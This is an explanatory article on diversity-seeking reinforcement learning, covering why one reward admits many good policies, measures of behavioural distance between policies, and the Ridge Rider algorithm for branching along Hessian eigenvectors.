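# Finding multiple distinct policies for one reinforcement learning task

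## Why one reward can have many good policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to earn reward. The designer of a task decides what earns reward but mostly leaves open how to earn it, so different ways of behaving can score equally well. Ordinary training produces one of them. Diversity-seeking methods aim to produce several, for reasons such as making robots more robust or checking what a trained agent has learned.

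### States, rewards and policies

An agent works through its task in steps. At each step it is in a *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, and it picks an *action*. The task then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be zero or negative. In a platform game, the state might be the position of the character and of every obstacle, the actions might be running and jumping, and the reward might be 1 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards in it is a *trajectory*.

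The *return* is the total reward in an episode. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. The task and the policy usually both involve some randomness, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories a policy produces.

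In most current work the policy is a neural network, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine its output. *Policy gradient* methods adjust them as follows. The agent plays some episodes with its current parameters, the algorithm estimates from those episodes which small change to the parameters would raise expected return fastest, it makes that change, and the cycle repeats. In effect, actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable. (Many authors write the same procedure upside down, as descent on a loss, where the loss is the return with its sign reversed.)

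Murphy notes that, for many common kinds of policy, such methods provably converge to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. This policy may not be the best or the only good one. In much of deep learning this hardly matters, because most local optima seem about as good as the best. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) argues that it matters in reinforcement learning, where two local optima can be substantially different strategies.

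### Where the extra policies come from

Even a simple finite task can have many optimal policies. Each state has one highest attainable expected return, and any policy that chooses only among the actions tied for best will attain it. If only two actions tie in a single state, an agent can always take one, always take the other, or mix them in any proportion, which gives infinitely many optimal policies.

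Symmetry is a common cause of ties. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) defines a symmetry as a one-to-one mapping φ of the parameter space onto itself that never changes the loss: L(θ) = L(φ(θ)) for every θ. Some symmetries leave the policy itself unchanged. For example, swapping two interchangeable units inside a network rearranges the parameters but doesn't affect any action. But swapping the suits in a card game where suits are interchangeable can produce a policy that plays differently. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, a team might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card". A team that learned the same convention with blue would score exactly as well, but players from the two teams would play very badly together.

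Different routes can earn equal or nearly equal returns even when the task has no symmetry. Suppose a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right. If the left route is two steps longer, taking it lowers the return by about 2 per cent at γ = 0.99. A *near-optimal* policy earns at least a stated fraction of the best known return, so whether the left route qualifies depends on the fraction chosen. It qualifies at a threshold of 95 per cent.

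Policies can also differ in habits that do not affect the total reward. If the designer does not discount rewards and sets a generous time limit, a game character can hop as it walks along a flat stretch, or pause before a jump it has plenty of time to make, and still score just as well. Ten independent yes-or-no habits of this kind produce 1,024 policies, though few people would want a list of them.

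Tasks with several agents can also have many good policies because they can have more than one Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In the stag hunt, a standard game theory example, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone. The stag equilibrium has the higher return, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the gap between equilibria can be substantial. A search that keeps only policies close to the best return would therefore miss some equilibria.

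The last source is harder to see because it lies outside the *training distribution*, the set of levels, starting states and situations that an agent meets while it learns. Return in training depends only on what the agent does in those situations, but its policy also assigns probabilities to actions everywhere else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both perform well on the training data but behave differently on test data. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the initial parameter values, and on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

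### Why repeated runs tend to agree

The obvious way to collect several policies is to train several times with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, such as the initial parameters and the actions that the agent samples. The resulting policies are often less varied than one might hope. In *Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) attribute this to a bias of gradient descent towards "easy" solutions. If two solutions are equally good and one is easier to find, training will probably find only that one.

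Part of the explanation is that training can start near a saddle point, where the loss surface is level but curves downwards in some directions. An untrained network that gives all actions about equal probability may well be near one. Close to the saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle along a downward-curving direction by 1 + αc, where α is the step size and c measures how sharply the surface curves downwards in that direction. If α = 0.1, with c = 2 in one direction and c = 1 in another, then after 50 steps the distance has grown about 9,100-fold along the sharper direction and about 117-fold along the gentler one. For the two distances to be equal by then, a random start would have to be nearly 80 times further from the saddle along the gentler direction than along the sharper one. Parker-Holder and colleagues show that gradient descent from anywhere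 near a saddle turns towards the direction of sharpest descent, so restarting from nearby points is a poor way to reach the others.

The other part concerns what the agent happens to experience. A branching maze might have one reward two left turns from the start and another at the far end of a branch lined with penalties. An untrained agent, moving more or less at random, will often find the near reward. It will rarely find the far one, and only after taking losses, so nearly all the early evidence favours turning left. Pacchiano and colleagues tested this on small randomly generated trees of about this form, 20 at each of four depths. On average, gradient descent found fewer than half of the solutions, whether it started from random parameters or from the saddle. The trees are tiny, so the figure is weak evidence about rates in larger tasks, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on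 size. Training many policies side by side does not always help. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which whole populations ended up with visually identical strategies.

Changing the random seed does make a difference when solutions are equally easy to find. Two Hanabi conventions that differ only in colour have the same curvature and turn up equally often in random play, so separate runs can learn different ones by chance. A new seed therefore tends to change the arbitrary part of a solution without finding solutions that are harder to reach, so ten runs that agree are weak evidence that a task has only one good policy.

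### What several policies are good for

One reason to search for different policies is to find a better one. If the easy solution is mediocre, requiring the search to produce something different may lead it to a better policy, such as one that reaches the far end of a maze. Diversity is only a means here, so the search can stop once it finds the best policy.

Robustness is a reason to keep searching after finding one good policy. Parker-Holder and colleagues observe that two very different policies can earn the same reward, but one may cope much better with disturbances. Even if nobody knows in advance which disturbance will come, a robot with several working gaits can try another when its usual one fails.

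Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt. An agent that has only played with copies of itself may depend on private conventions, like the red hint above. Researchers can detect this with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether they work together. A varied set of policies can provide practice partners and help a designer find conventions that a stranger would probably arrive at independently.

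People often want to find several solutions and choose among them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues mention natural dialogue in chatbots, the search for a target molecule and the generation of new designs. In such cases a person may recognise a good answer without being able to write down a reward for it. Refining the reward to optimise directly for the desired property may not work either. Parker-Holder and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some properties cannot, by definition, be optimised directly. An agent that has trained with someone is no longer playing with a stranger, and a level used for training no longer tests performance on unseen levels.

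The most demanding purpose is to list what a trained agent might have learned. When an agent does well in training, several goals could explain its behaviour. A *goal* here is the outcome that a policy steers towards across a range of situations, including ones absent from training. If a search could find policies with those other goals, a developer could look for situations where the policies act differently and test the agent there.

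Such a list would guard against *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe this as a failure in which an agent gets low reward in a new environment and still acts capably, but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it trained on. The unintended goal is called a *proxy goal*, and it earned about as much reward in training as the intended one. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck, which is a different and usually less harmful failure.

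### A level with two routes and two goals

A small invented task illustrates how policies can differ in route and in goal. An agent starts at the left of a level and can cross it by an upper or a lower route, which are equally long and safe. The obstacles vary from level to level, but in training a coin always fills the passage at the right-hand end, so the agent can't reach the end without touching it. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards.

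This task is modeled on CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character in CoinRun also starts at the far left, and only the coin gives a reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes two candidate rewards for the game, R, which gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′, which gives 1 when it first gets to the right end of the level. Because the coin is always at the end in training, every training trajectory earns the same under both. An agent might therefore have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end, and it could take either of two routes, which makes four possible policies.

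| Policy | Route | Return in training | Where it heads if the coin lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-coin | Upper | 1 | The coin |
| Upper-end | Upper | 1 | The right-hand end |
| Lower-coin | Lower | 1 | The coin |
| Lower-end | Lower | 1 | The right-hand end |

An observer can distinguish an upper policy from a lower one by watching a single training episode, but can't distinguish upper-coin from upper-end by watching any number of them, because those two policies take the same actions in every state that occurs in training. Their actions differ only when someone moves the coin, as experimenters later did in CoinRun itself.

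The four policies are idealised. A real network might take the upper route on some levels and the lower on others, or detour for the coin only when it is close.

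## Measuring how different two policies are

A search for several policies needs a way to tell whether a new policy differs from those already found. Researchers use a *behavioural distance*, a number that measures how differently two policies act or how different the states they reach are. Comparing network parameters would not work, because networks with different parameters can take exactly the same actions.

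In mathematics, a distance is a *metric* if it is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and is never shortened by a detour. Many behavioural distances break at least one of these rules. Each also ignores some aspect of behaviour, so researchers who use different distances can disagree about which policies count as new.

### Comparing actions

The most direct method is to put both policies in the same state and compare the probabilities they give to each action. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, write every measure of this kind in one form:

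D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = average over states s drawn from q of D_A( πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s) )

Here πᵢ(·|s) is the list of action probabilities that policy i gives in state s, and D_A compares two such lists. Using the formula requires choosing both D_A and the distribution of states q.

The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the share of states in which the two policies pick different actions. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses it to check that the partners an agent meets in testing differ from those it met in training. Hand-written partners and partners trained with reinforcement learning typically chose different actions in more than half of the states.

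A yes-or-no comparison suits actions with no natural order, such as the four directions on a grid. It makes less sense for a poker bet, where raising by 10 chips is much closer to raising by 11 than to raising by 1,000. For this reason, *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing game-playing programs from their behaviour, uses graded distances for bet sizes and turning rates.

When policies choose at random, the usual comparison is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

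D_KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

D_KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q match and grows when P often picks actions that Q rarely picks. The order matters. If P splits evenly between two actions and Q picks the first 99 per cent of the time, D_KL(P‖Q) is 1.61 but D_KL(Q‖P) is only 0.64 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). If P ever picks an action that Q never picks, D_KL(P‖Q) is infinite. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a symmetric version, which doesn't depend on the order, to compare policies from separate runs of one algorithm.

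The Jensen-Shannon divergence deals with both problems by comparing each list with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. *JSON-Bag* (2025) notes that its square root is a metric, and defines the distance between two game-playing agents as the average of this square root over a chosen set of game states.

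For robots and other tasks where an action is a set of numbers, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler description. Their method, diversity via determinants (DvD), records the action that a policy takes in each of N states and joins the results into one long vector, φ(θ). A robot with 6 motors and a sample of 20 states gives a vector of 120 numbers. The ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors then measures how different the policies are, and a kernel turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

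k(φᵢ, φⱼ) = exp( −‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2l² )

The length scale l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. DvD then combines the similarities of a whole population into one determinant. If the policies are deterministic and the vector covers every state of a finite task, policies with equal vectors are identical. In practice the vector covers only a sample of states, so it doesn't capture differences in other states.

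All these measures ignore what the actions do. Walking into a wall and standing still are different actions with the same result. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated footballer far from the play, whose random actions can produce a high diversity score while the team attacks exactly as before.

### Why maximising KL divergence lowers entropy

KL divergence has another drawback when the aim is to make it large. Zhou and colleagues show this by adding it up along the trajectories of the new policy πᵢ and splitting the logarithm:

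D_KL(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[ Σₜ log( πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) / πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

= E[ −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ) ] − E[ −Σₜ log πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

E means the average over trajectories of the new policy πᵢ. The first term is the *cross-entropy*, which is large when the new policy takes actions that the old policy πⱼ would rarely take. The second is the *entropy* of the new policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Because the entropy is subtracted, training can increase the divergence just by making the new policy less random.

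Suppose that in some state the old policy picks action A with probability 0.8 and actions B and C with probability 0.1 each. A new policy that always picks B and one that splits evenly between B and C both never pick A, and both have a cross-entropy of log 10, or 2.30. But the even split has an entropy of 0.69, so its KL divergence is 1.61, compared with 2.30 for always picking B.

The effect can be much larger for continuous actions. Suppose an old policy sets a motor to some average value with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and a new policy has the same average. Reducing the new policy's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the KL divergence from 0 to 1.8, and every further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3. The KL divergence can therefore grow without limit while the average action stays the same. That first reduction slightly lowers the new policy's cross-entropy with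 the old one, from 0.73 to 0.23.

Low entropy is a problem because the agent learns by trying things. A policy that settles on one action early stops collecting evidence about the others, and many training algorithms add a small bonus for entropy to prevent this. A KL bonus works against it. Zhou and colleagues therefore use only the first term as their diversity measure:

D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[ −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

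Using cross-entropy removes the penalty on randomness but does little to encourage it. In a single state with a few discrete actions, cross-entropy is highest for a policy that always picks the old policy's least likely action. Cross-entropy is also not a metric, because the cross-entropy of a policy with itself is its entropy, which is usually above zero. A few rare actions can dominate the total. One action that the old policy would take once in a million times adds 13.8, about as much as 20 actions that it would take half the time. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that rewarding unusual actions may produce changes nobody can see.

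### Comparing whole trajectories

One can compare the probabilities that two policies give to each complete trajectory, instead of comparing their actions state by state. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the task's probability of the next state. Lupu and colleagues introduced Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) in 2021 for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policies' trajectory distributions. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on TrajeDi.

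The algorithm can compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence without a model of the task. The formula only uses the ratio of a trajectory's probability under one policy to its average probability under both. The task's starting-state and transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of this ratio, so they cancel and leave only the action probabilities.

They cancel in the formula, but the drawback is that any difference between trajectories counts as a complete difference. If two deterministic policies differ in one action out of a thousand, neither can produce the other's trajectory, and the divergence is at its maximum of log 2. TrajeDi reduces this problem with a discount factor that controls how much of the surrounding trajectory enters each comparison. With a discount factor of 1, TrajeDi compares whole trajectories, and with 0 it counts how often the policies choose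 different actions.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that measures of this type ignore the task reward. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, for example, players can take many paths across the kitchen while doing the same job, and the divergence counts these paths as different.

### Comparing the states that policies reach

The *state occupancy* of a policy is how often it visits each state. For an episode with steps 0 to T, *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) defines it as

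d(s) = (1 / (T + 1)) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s)

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a version for endless tasks that weights step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ, so early states count more. Either version can also count state-action pairs. The expected return is then the sum of occupancy times reward over all pairs, multiplied by a constant to correct for the scaling.

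The occupancy of state-action pairs determines the policy, because dividing the frequency of a pair (s, a) by the frequency of state s gives the probability of action a in s. *AutoQD* (2025) calls occupancy a complete characterization of a policy's behaviour for this reason. But the division is 0/0 in a state that the policy never visits, so comparing occupancies from training can't show what either policy would do in an unfamiliar situation.

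Liu and colleagues compare occupancies with an *f-divergence*, a family that includes KL and Jensen-Shannon. (They also measure diversity by the payoffs a policy gets against different opponents.) These divergences measure only how much two distributions overlap. Three other comparisons use more information about the states.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares samples with a similarity function k. If x and x′ come from the first policy, and y and y′ from the second, then

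MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The result is large when samples from the same policy are more similar to each other than to samples from the other policy. The samples can be single states or, as in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (2019), whole trajectories. A common choice of k is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two samples must be to count as similar.

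*Expected features* reduce each policy to a short list of averages. A designer picks features f(s, a), such as height and speed, and computes

ψ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

These totals are also known as *successor features*, and the distance between two policies is ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖. They are quick to compare but keep only the average. If height is the only feature, a policy that takes a high route half the time and an equally low route the other half looks the same as one that always goes through the middle.

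The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, treats each occupancy as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other:

W = min over m of E[ d(s, s′) ], with the pair (s, s′) drawn from m

Here d is a distance between states, and m is a plan that matches the states the first policy visits with those the second visits, in proportion to how often each policy visits them. Once the two sets of states no longer overlap, W still grows as they move further apart, but an f-divergence does not.

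Instead of using a formula, researchers can also train a classifier to guess which policy produced a given state. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) rewards policies that such a classifier can tell apart. The paper contrasts this method with TrajeDi, which compares policies by their actions.

### Descriptors chosen by hand

If a designer already knows which differences matter, the simplest approach is to measure them. A *behavioural descriptor* b turns a trajectory into a few numbers, and the distance between policies i and j is ‖b(τᵢ) − b(τⱼ)‖, where τᵢ and τⱼ are their trajectories. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that researchers commonly use the final (x, y) position as the descriptor for walking robots. This leaves out everything else, such as the path or the gait.

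Zhou and colleagues compared their own method, which needs no descriptors, with an evolutionary method that requires them. In Escalation, a game in which two players step together onto a moving light, each possible number of joint steps is a separate equilibrium. The evolutionary method used that number as its descriptor and found 10 equilibria, while their method found 7.7 on average. In a navigation task with four landmarks, the descriptor was the nearest landmark. When the landmarks moved between episodes, the evolutionary method found only 1.6 of the four, while their method found all four. Zhou and colleagues observed that the evolutionary method often stored policies that had not finished training, so the descriptor may not have caused its poor result in this task.

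Researchers also have to choose a descriptor before the search starts. Zhou and colleagues could not predict what kinds of behaviour would emerge in battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and finding out was much of the reason for searching.

### The case for state distance

Fu and colleagues argue that people judge behaviour mostly by how far apart the resulting states are, and that the usual measures leave this out. Their main counterexample is a 5 × 5 grid that an agent crosses from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right and down. Policies π₁ and π₂ both zigzag along the diagonal. Policy π₃ follows the edge of the grid. Most people would call π₁ and π₂ similar and π₃ different, but the action measures do not agree:

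| Measure | π₁ and π₂ (both diagonal) | π₁ and π₃ (diagonal and edge) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon, whole trajectories | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of actions that differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Earth mover's distance between states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The two zigzags keep meeting on the diagonal and leaving it in opposite directions, so they often disagree. The diagonal and edge policies disagree at the start and then rarely visit the same cell. The earth mover's distance, here the total distance needed to move the seven cells between start and finish on one path onto those on the other, is the only measure in the table that matches the human judgement.

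Policies π₄ and π₅ visit none of the cells that π₃ visits, so a measure of occupancy overlap puts both at the maximum distance from π₃. The measure doesn't reflect that π₃ and π₄ both stay near the upper edge, while π₅ does not.

Fu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that includes the distance between states explicitly:

D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[ g( d(s, s′) ) ], with the pair (s, s′) drawn from m

As before, m pairs states from the two policies. The function g increases with distance and can rescale it. Fu and colleagues use two versions of this measure in SIPO, their search algorithm. One pairs states at random and sets g to minus a Gaussian kernel, so the measure rises as the states become less alike. The other is the Wasserstein distance. Trying every matching is infeasible in a large task, so they estimate this distance by training a network to give high values to the new policy's states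 and low values to the old policy's, while limiting how sharply its output can change between nearby states.

The argument against action measures is convincing, but the one against occupancy measures goes too far. Fu and colleagues include MMD among the measures that ignore the distance between states, but MMD with a Gaussian kernel depends on that distance. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) uses kernels because they give the state space a notion of similarity. How well MMD reflects distance depends on the kernel's width σ. With σ = 1, states 6 units apart and states 10 units apart both have a similarity of practically zero, so MMD measures little more than overlap. With σ = 6, the similarities are 0.61 and 0.25, so MMD can distinguish the two distances. The first of Fu and colleagues' two versions is the cross term of MMD. It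 omits the other two terms, so a policy's distance from itself increases as its states spread out.

State distance also requires a suitable function d for comparing two states. Coordinates mix quantities with different units, such as position and health points, and two positions on either side of a wall can be close together but many steps apart. Fu and colleagues assume the state is given as a list of objects and their properties, and say that performance may depend on learned features when only images are available.

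### Measuring the two routes

The invented level with a coin at its right-hand end shows how much these choices matter. Suppose one action lifts the agent from the start to the upper route, 3 units above, and another drops it to the lower route, 3 units below. Eight steps to the right take it to the end of the route, and one more action returns it to the middle, where it touches the coin. An episode therefore has ten actions and eleven states, including the last. The agent can also hop, which lands it exactly where a step to the right would. Also suppose that an agent placed on the other route would finish the crossing there in the normal way.

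| Pair of policies | Share of actions that differ | Jensen-Shannon, trajectories | Wasserstein, positions | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower route, 6 units apart | 0.1 | 0.69 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Upper and lower route, 2 units apart | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Both upper, one steps and one hops | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper-coin and upper-end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the average covers the states that both policies visit, the two routes differ in only one action out of ten, because the policies disagree only at the start. The Wasserstein distance is 54/11, or about 4.9, because nine of the eleven positions have to move 6 units.

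Hopping is eight times as big a change as taking the other route under the action measure. Its Wasserstein distance is zero, but would be nonzero if the state included vertical speed. The trajectory measure can't separate the first three pairs, and final position can't separate any of them because every policy ends at the coin.

Since upper-coin and upper-end act identically in training, no formula can separate them using training states alone.

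### Which states, and how much difference is enough

The value of 0.1 for the two routes depended on what each policy would do on a route it never takes. If each would turn back there instead, the policies would disagree in every state in the sample and the action distance would be 1, even though their behaviour in training would look the same. An average over states that only one policy visits therefore partly measures untested behaviour. This could reveal hidden differences, but it could also just pick up arbitrary outputs in states the network never trained on.

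Researchers differ in which states they use to compare policies. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses states that the trained policies reach, because it studies how much an algorithm's actual behaviour varies between runs. The teamwork benchmark records the states each partner reaches when paired with an agent that acts at random. *RevengeBench* uses states from the original program's games, because a reconstruction tested on its own games could score well by visiting only states where the right action is easy to guess. DvD samples states at random from recent training, and Parker-Holder and colleagues report that other ways of choosing them made little difference in their experiments with walking robots. The invented level shows why the choice could matter in other tasks.

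Averaging can also hide a difference that appears in the sample. If the coin is out of place in one in twenty sampled levels, and upper-coin and upper-end are on average 3 units apart in those levels, their overall distance is only 0.15.

Finally, these methods need a threshold δ above which two policies count as distinct. Fu and colleagues' thresholds for the Wasserstein version range from 0.004 in one football scenario to 0.2 in a StarCraft battle, so a value that works for one task may not suit another. To set δ, they train two policies without any diversity requirement, measure the distance between them, and multiply it by 1.2 or 1.4. A new policy must then differ more than an ordinary second run would. This works best if the two runs find the same strategy, because δ will be too high if they find different ones.

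Zhou and colleagues instead set their threshold at α times the cross-entropy between a completely random policy and the old one, with α between 0.3 and 1.1 depending on the task. When they raised α from 0.5 to 2 for a simulated humanoid, the diversity score of the first two policies rose from 0.60 to 0.75. They warn that a low α may accept a near-copy of the old policy, while a high α rejects many early trajectories and slows training.

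In the invented level, the same rule can oddly count a policy as new for hopping along the old route but not for taking a different one. Suppose the old policy takes the upper route and gives probability 0.96 to its preferred action in every state and 0.01 to each of the other four. A random policy then has a cross-entropy of 36.9 over ten actions, so α = 0.5 sets the threshold at 18.5. A policy that hops along the upper route scores 36.9 and counts as new. A policy that takes the lower route scores only 5.0 and doesn't count as new, unless the old policy would turn back on that route, which raises the score to 46.

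Even with a better distance, the number of policies found depends on the threshold δ and the order of discovery. Suppose the level also had a middle route, about 2.5 units from each of the others by the Wasserstein distance, and δ were 3. A search that found the upper route first could add the lower one, but a search that found the middle route first would reject the other two. With only the original two routes, a threshold of 4 gives two distinct policies and a threshold of 5 gives one. If the coin is in its usual place in every sampled level, no threshold above zero gives all four policies.

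## Ridge Rider: branching along eigenvectors of the Hessian

A behavioural distance can show that two policies differ, but not where to look for a different one. Ridge Rider, the algorithm of Parker-Holder and colleagues, starts several copies of a policy from one point and moves each along a different direction in which the loss curves downwards, including directions of slight curvature that gradient descent would miss. It uses no behavioural distance, so it doesn't check that the resulting policies act differently.

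### Curvature and saddle points

The gradient of a loss L lists its slope along each parameter. The *Hessian*, H, is the table of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. An *eigenvector* of the Hessian is a direction e, of length 1, that the Hessian only rescales:

H e = λ e

The number λ is the *eigenvalue* of e and equals the curvature of the loss along e. Where the gradient is zero, a small move of length t along e changes the loss by about ½λt², so if λ is negative, the loss falls in either direction along e. With n parameters, the Hessian has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

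A point with zero gradient is a local minimum if every eigenvalue is positive and a local maximum if every eigenvalue is negative. At a *saddle point*, some eigenvalues are positive and others are negative, as on a mountain pass, where the ground rises on both sides and falls ahead and behind.

### A loss with four minima

A loss with two parameters shows the difference between following the gradient and following eigenvectors:

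L(x, y) = −2x² − y²/2 + x⁴ + y⁴/16 + x²y²

At the origin the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has eigenvalue −4 along the x axis and −1 along the y axis. The four minima are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), each with a loss of −1. Strictly speaking, the origin is a local maximum rather than a saddle, because both eigenvalues are negative. Adding a third parameter z and a term z² to the loss would make it a saddle without changing anything that follows. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues, made the same objection to an illustration in it.

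Near the origin, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 + 4α and y by 1 + α, where α is the step size. Suppose training starts at (0.01, 0.01) and takes very small steps. By the time x has grown 50-fold to 0.5, y has grown only about 2.6-fold. Once x passes 0.71, the x²y² term pushes y back towards zero, and the run ends at (1, 0).

To reach (0, 2) instead, gradient descent has to start almost exactly on the y axis. At y = 0.1, x must be within about 0.00006 of zero. On a circle of radius 0.1, about 1 in 2,500 evenly spaced starting points lead to (0, 2) or (0, −2). On a circle of radius 0.01, about 1 in 2.5 million do.

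Ridge Rider reaches all four minima by following the eigenvectors in both directions from the origin. The paths along x lead to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the paths along y lead to (0, 2) and (0, −2). With steps of length 0.1, each x path takes 10 steps and each y path takes 20. Step length doesn't depend on the slope, so gentle curvature doesn't slow the search.

The search doesn't have to follow the eigenvector all the way. Along the y axis, the curvature turns positive at y = 1.15. From there, gradient descent ends at (0, 2) if x is within about 0.58 of zero, compared with 0.00006 at y = 0.1.

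This example is unusually easy because the minima lie on straight lines through the origin along the eigenvectors. In general, the eigenvectors change direction as the parameters change, and a path that follows one can bend around a minimum or stop somewhere that is not a minimum.

### The algorithm step by step

Ridge Rider starts at a *maximally invariant saddle*. This is the point with the smallest gradient among all parameter settings that the symmetries of the task leave unchanged:

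θ_MIS = argmin |∇J(θ)|, subject to φ(θ) = θ for every symmetry φ

Here J is the expected return. In a card game with interchangeable suits, a policy at this point treats every suit alike, so it does not yet follow any convention. The designer does not need to know the symmetries. For *tabular* policies, which store separate numbers for each state instead of using a neural network, Parker-Holder and colleagues find the starting point by making the gradient small and the entropy large. For neural network classifiers, they start with all parameters close to zero.

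A routine named GetRidges then computes the Hessian and lists its *ridges*, the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. It can keep only the few with the most negative eigenvalues. The algorithm makes a copy of the policy for each ridge, or two copies if it follows the ridge in both directions.

Each copy takes a step of length α along its ridge, θ ← θ − αe. The Hessian is slightly different at the new point, so UpdateRidge computes the eigenvectors again and picks the one with the largest overlap (dot product) with the old one. An algorithm that always followed the most negative eigenvalue could turn off the ridge. In the two-variable example, the x direction has the lower eigenvalue at the origin, but both eigenvalues are −0.4 at x = 0.55 and the y direction has the lower one after that, so the algorithm would turn off the ridge there.

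EndRide determines when to stop following a ridge. It can check whether the curvature is still negative, whether the loss is still falling, or whether the eigenvector has turned too sharply. GetRidges then runs again at the point where the ride ended, and the new ridges go into an *archive* of branches to explore. Taking the oldest branch first gives a breadth-first search, which tries every initial ridge before going deeper, while taking the newest first gives a depth-first search. A branch ends when it reaches a point with no negative curvature, from which gradient descent can find the minimum.

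For each policy, the algorithm also records a *fingerprint*, which lists the rank of the ridge taken at each branching point. For example, the fingerprint [2, 0] means the third-ranked ridge at the start and the top-ranked one at the next branching point. The number of branches grows quickly. If every branching point offers six ridges and the search follows each in both directions, three rounds give up to 1,728 policies.

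### When the loss is certain to fall

Theorem 1 of the paper gives conditions under which two steps along a ridge lower the loss by at least γα|∇L|. The eigenvector must have a correlation of at least γ with the gradient, where γ is above zero. The step must also be small enough:

α ≤ (gap × γ²) / 16β

The gap is the distance from the ridge's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue, and β limits how fast the Hessian can change. When the gap is small, even a small move can rotate the ridge a long way, and it may no longer point downhill.

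At an exact saddle the gradient is zero, so it has no correlation with any eigenvector. But the first step creates a gradient of size α|λ| along the ridge, and later steps add to it. If the steps are small, the loss keeps falling as long as the eigenvalue stays negative and successive eigenvectors point in roughly the same direction.

The theorem does not cover repeated eigenvalues, because the gap between them is zero and no positive step size satisfies the condition. This exception matters because symmetric tasks produce repeated eigenvalues. One NeurIPS reviewer of the Ridge Rider paper also doubted that the correlation condition would hold in networks with millions of parameters.

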